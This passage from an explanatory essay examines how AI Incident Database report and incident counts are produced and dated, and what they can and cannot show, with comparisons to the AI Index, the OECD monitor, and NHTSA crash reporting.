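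Incident boundaries often seem to follow the news coverage. The Discord bans reached the database through a story about all of them, whereas the dog scams had separate victims in separate towns. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to let a headline set an incident's boundary without independent review, but editors can't recover details that no source has published, as with the Tesla crashes in incident 711.

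## What report counts and incident counts measure

Journalists and researchers count the database's records despite their uneven sizes. In January 2026 the database had over 5,000 reports but fewer than 1,400 incidents, so anyone who mistook reports for incidents would overstate the number of events almost fourfold.

| Date | Reports | Incidents | Reports per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2021 | 1,174 | 77 | 15 |
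| November 2022 | Over 2,000 | Over 300 | About 7 |
| September 2024 | Over 3,000 | Over 750 | About 4 |
| October 2024 | 3,805 | 815 | 4.7 |
| January 2026 | Over 5,000 | IDs up to 1361 | Just under 4 |
| Late November 2026 | No newer total | IDs up to at least 1836 | Unknown |

McGregor gave the earliest totals to The Batch for *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, a newsletter article about the launch. The 2022 totals come from McGregor and colleagues, and the rounded 2024 totals from Paeth and colleagues. Russo and colleagues' copy of the database, which excludes the issues, gives exact figures for October 2024. *Funding the AIID*, a fundraising post by McGregor (2026), gives the report total for January.

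The number of current incidents is probably a little lower than the highest incident ID, because editors retire duplicates and can remove unsupported records. But the highest ID may be higher than 1836, which is only the highest visible on the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page. That page leaves out incidents that don't involve those companies.

### Why the ratio fell

Most of the drop in reports per incident seems to have come soon after the launch. Between the first two rows of the table, the database gained roughly 830 reports and 220 incidents, or nearly 4 reports per new incident. It gained about 3.5 per new incident from then until October 2024, and about 2.2 from October 2024 to January 2026. These figures are rough because some totals are rounded and some of the new reports belong to old incidents. The overall average has kept falling since the early drop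 largely because the first 77 incidents, which average 15 reports each, are a shrinking part of the database.

The best-supported explanation is that editors changed what they collected. McGregor originally wanted many accounts of each event. More recently, editors have tried to find events they had missed. In early 2026, for example, Atherton ran concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe. An incident found this way probably has only one or two reports. The current advice to skip reprints would also lower the ratio of reports to incidents, but it's unclear how strictly editors followed it in earlier years.

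There is less evidence that journalists have lost interest in individual AI failures. Incident 1375, about OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, already has 45 reports, more than twice as many as the Boeing crashes had in January. Recent incidents have also had less time to attract lawsuits and follow-up stories, so their average number of reports may rise.

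### What a report count follows

A report count depends on what the press covers and what people submit. Booth (2026), in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, gives Atherton's view that journalists cover only some real incidents, and that people submit only some of that coverage to the database. Submissions depend heavily on a few people. Atherton submitted 3,336 reports himself, probably around half of the total, so the count would have grown much more slowly without him.

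Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to miss harms inside private organizations and harms that look like ordinary administration, such as an algorithm refusing someone a benefit. Press freedom and access to court records also affect which incidents are recorded. A country may have no incidents in the database because no one reports them.

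Coverage can also vary with politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how news outlets in different countries, and US outlets with different political leanings, cover AI risks. It recommends that regulators account for this variation when they use news as evidence.

Report counts are more useful for studying the public reaction to an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) uses the database's news stories as evidence of how different groups in society respond to AI harms. Forty-five reports on one shooting are informative for that purpose, but they provide very little evidence of how often chatbots are involved in shootings.

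### What an incident count leaves out

Counting incidents removes repeated coverage of the same event, so it is better for most questions about harm. But an incident is counted only if it reaches the public record and an editor finds it and has time to process it.

The incident count also doesn't reflect severity or the number of victims. A deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated, counts as one incident (number 1492). An AI-generated image that won a photography competition in Inner Mongolia before the organizers revoked the prize also counts as one (number 1601). The database's main record of the chatbot Grok producing sexualized images, incident 1329, adds one to the total as well, although Booth cites an estimate that Grok was at one point producing 6,700 of them an hour.

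Outside researchers have tried to add the missing information. The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes language-model classifications of every incident in the database, including ratings on a severity scale that covers 13 categories of harm. These could be a big improvement on raw totals, but Booth noted in January 2026 that the researchers had not fully validated the approach.

Comparing companies by incident count is particularly risky. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. Atherton gives the example of scams on Facebook, where the reporting implicates Meta but doesn't identify the tool that made the fake video, so only Meta's count goes up. A company can also have a high count because it sells many products, or because editors used to apply its tag too freely.

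### Which year an incident belongs to

To draw a trend, researchers need a date for each incident. Atherton and McGregor give editors this order of preference:

1. The date of the harmful event.
2. The date when harm first occurred, if it was ongoing.
3. The earliest identifiable event in a bounded series.
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, if the underlying date can't be established.
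5. The first public report of harm.
6. The publication date of the baseline report, meaning the source the editor used to create the record.

The last three are fallbacks, and they can place an incident in a later year than the harm. A surge of lawsuits over old events could therefore look like a rise in new harm. An early date may also be approximate. In the summer 2026 batch, both incidents from 2020 are dated January 1, which looks like a placeholder for an unknown day.

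The order makes sense for describing events, but it means that past years are never finished. Here are the 148 IDs that Atherton listed for May through July 2026, sorted by incident date:

| Year of incident | New IDs |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 91 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2024 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2020 | 2 |
| No date listed | 4 |

More than a third of the incidents in the batch counted toward an earlier year's total. Between April and August, this batch alone added 41 incidents to the 2025 total. The most recent year in any chart is therefore the least complete, and a dip at the end may disappear once editors add the missing incidents.

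Counting by the date editors created each ID would avoid this problem, but it would mostly measure their workload. They added 101 IDs from August through October 2025, then 108, 109 and 148 in the next three quarters. They added at least 218 more between August and late November 2026. The increase could reflect more harm, more reporting or more hours spent on the database.

Atherton's search of Kosovo's local news shows how much one editor's effort can affect incident counts. It accounts for 15 of the 148 IDs, six from 2025 and nine from 2026. Fourteen of those are among the 25 IDs in his category for political influence operations. The closest category in the previous quarter's roundup had 16 IDs, so the count rose by more than half, but without Kosovo it would have fallen to 11. The increase therefore doesn't show that political manipulation with AI became more common. The Kosovo records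 are still worth having, and a similar search in another small country might find just as many.

### The AI Index figures

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a count of 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. These are probably the best-known figures from the database.

The report describes these as incidents "reported" in each year, but it must use the incident date, because its chart begins in 2012, eight years before the database launched. According to a footnote, the totals change, including those for previous years.

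The figure for 2024 seems to be out of date. The 2025 edition of the AI Index also gave 233, but editors have since added more incidents from 2024, including seven between November 2025 and January 2026. If Stanford HAI reused the old number, the comparison is fairer than it would be with an updated one, because editors had had only a few months to find each year's incidents. Both totals would be higher now. The summer batch alone would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 403, assuming editors haven't merged or removed any of that year's other incidents.

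So the figures support only the claim that editors had found many more incidents for 2025 than they had found for 2024 at about the same stage. One likely reason is that AI caused more harm, since people use it much more, but Atherton told Booth that the rise also partly reflects greater media scrutiny. The mix of incidents is some evidence that scrutiny doesn't explain the whole rise. Booth found that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. If journalists had only become more interested in AI in general, all of these would probably have risen. But journalists may have become especially interested in deepfake scams.

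Others have repeated the series with varying care. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) used the previous edition. According to its notes, the true number is probably higher and past years can change, although the title suggests a worldwide total. Booth's article describes the trend using both "reports of AI-related incidents" and "incidents", so it is hard to tell which rose by 50% a year.

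In June 2026 McGregor, the database's founder, called it "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". In October he and Atherton cautioned researchers against treating it as a complete census. The June description is defensible if "standard" means that many people rely on the database, and Stanford HAI uses it as its primary source. The October warning is a much better description of what the numbers can show.

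### Counting with software

The OECD's monitor avoids the limits of a small editorial team, but has different problems. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Language models then do most of what the AIID's editors do by hand:

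1. A small model filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
3. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles.
4. The software finds the ten existing events with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

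The software behind the OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. The AIID has no such cutoff, so a long-running story is more likely to be counted several times in the monitor than in the AIID.

The monitor's totals are far higher. Stanford HAI's chart shows 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID had for the whole of 2025. That was the monitor's highest month so far, and its six-month average was 326. Some of the difference must come from wider coverage, because the monitor covers many languages and doesn't depend on submissions. Some probably comes from counting single events as several incidents, but someone would have to read the entries to find out how much.

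Both databases show a sharp increase, according to Stanford HAI. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both depend on the news and would rise together if newspapers wrote more about AI. The OECD's monitor also switched to language models in November 2024, and the OECD has been reprocessing its older records since then. One helpful check is to compare incidents with all AI news. According to the OECD's website, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of that news.

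### What a rate would need

Mandatory reporting would reduce the dependence on journalists, but one event could still produce several reports. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. NHTSA notes that a carmaker and the company operating the car may both report the same crash. Researchers therefore have to group the reports before they can count crashes. NHTSA also cautions that the totals are not adjusted for how many vehicles each company has on the road or how far they drive.

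This last problem applies to every count in this section. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, meaning how much people used the system or came into contact with it. Aviation uses passenger miles, and the obvious choice for robotaxis is miles driven.

The summer 2026 batch has seven incidents with Waymo in the title and three with Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company. Waymo could still have fewer incidents per mile. If its cars had driven ten times as far as Zoox's in the same period, its rate would be less than a quarter of Zoox's. Comparing the rates would be meaningful only if the editors were equally likely to hear about both companies' incidents and the incidents were about equally serious.

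A survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey comes closer to measuring a rate, because it asked a known group of organizations about their own experience. The share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AIID's count rose by 55%. Among the affected organizations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey did not cover China, and companies may not notice or admit every incident. It also doesn't measure how much more each organization used AI in the second year.

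For many kinds of harm, it isn't clear what to divide the incident count by to get a rate. Police forces could in principle publish how many facial recognition searches they run, and chatbot companies could publish the number of conversations. The chatbot figures would need to be separated by version, because the model behind a chatbot can change while its name stays the same. For deepfake scams, the closest equivalent might be the number of people who saw the fake video, which only the platforms could estimate.
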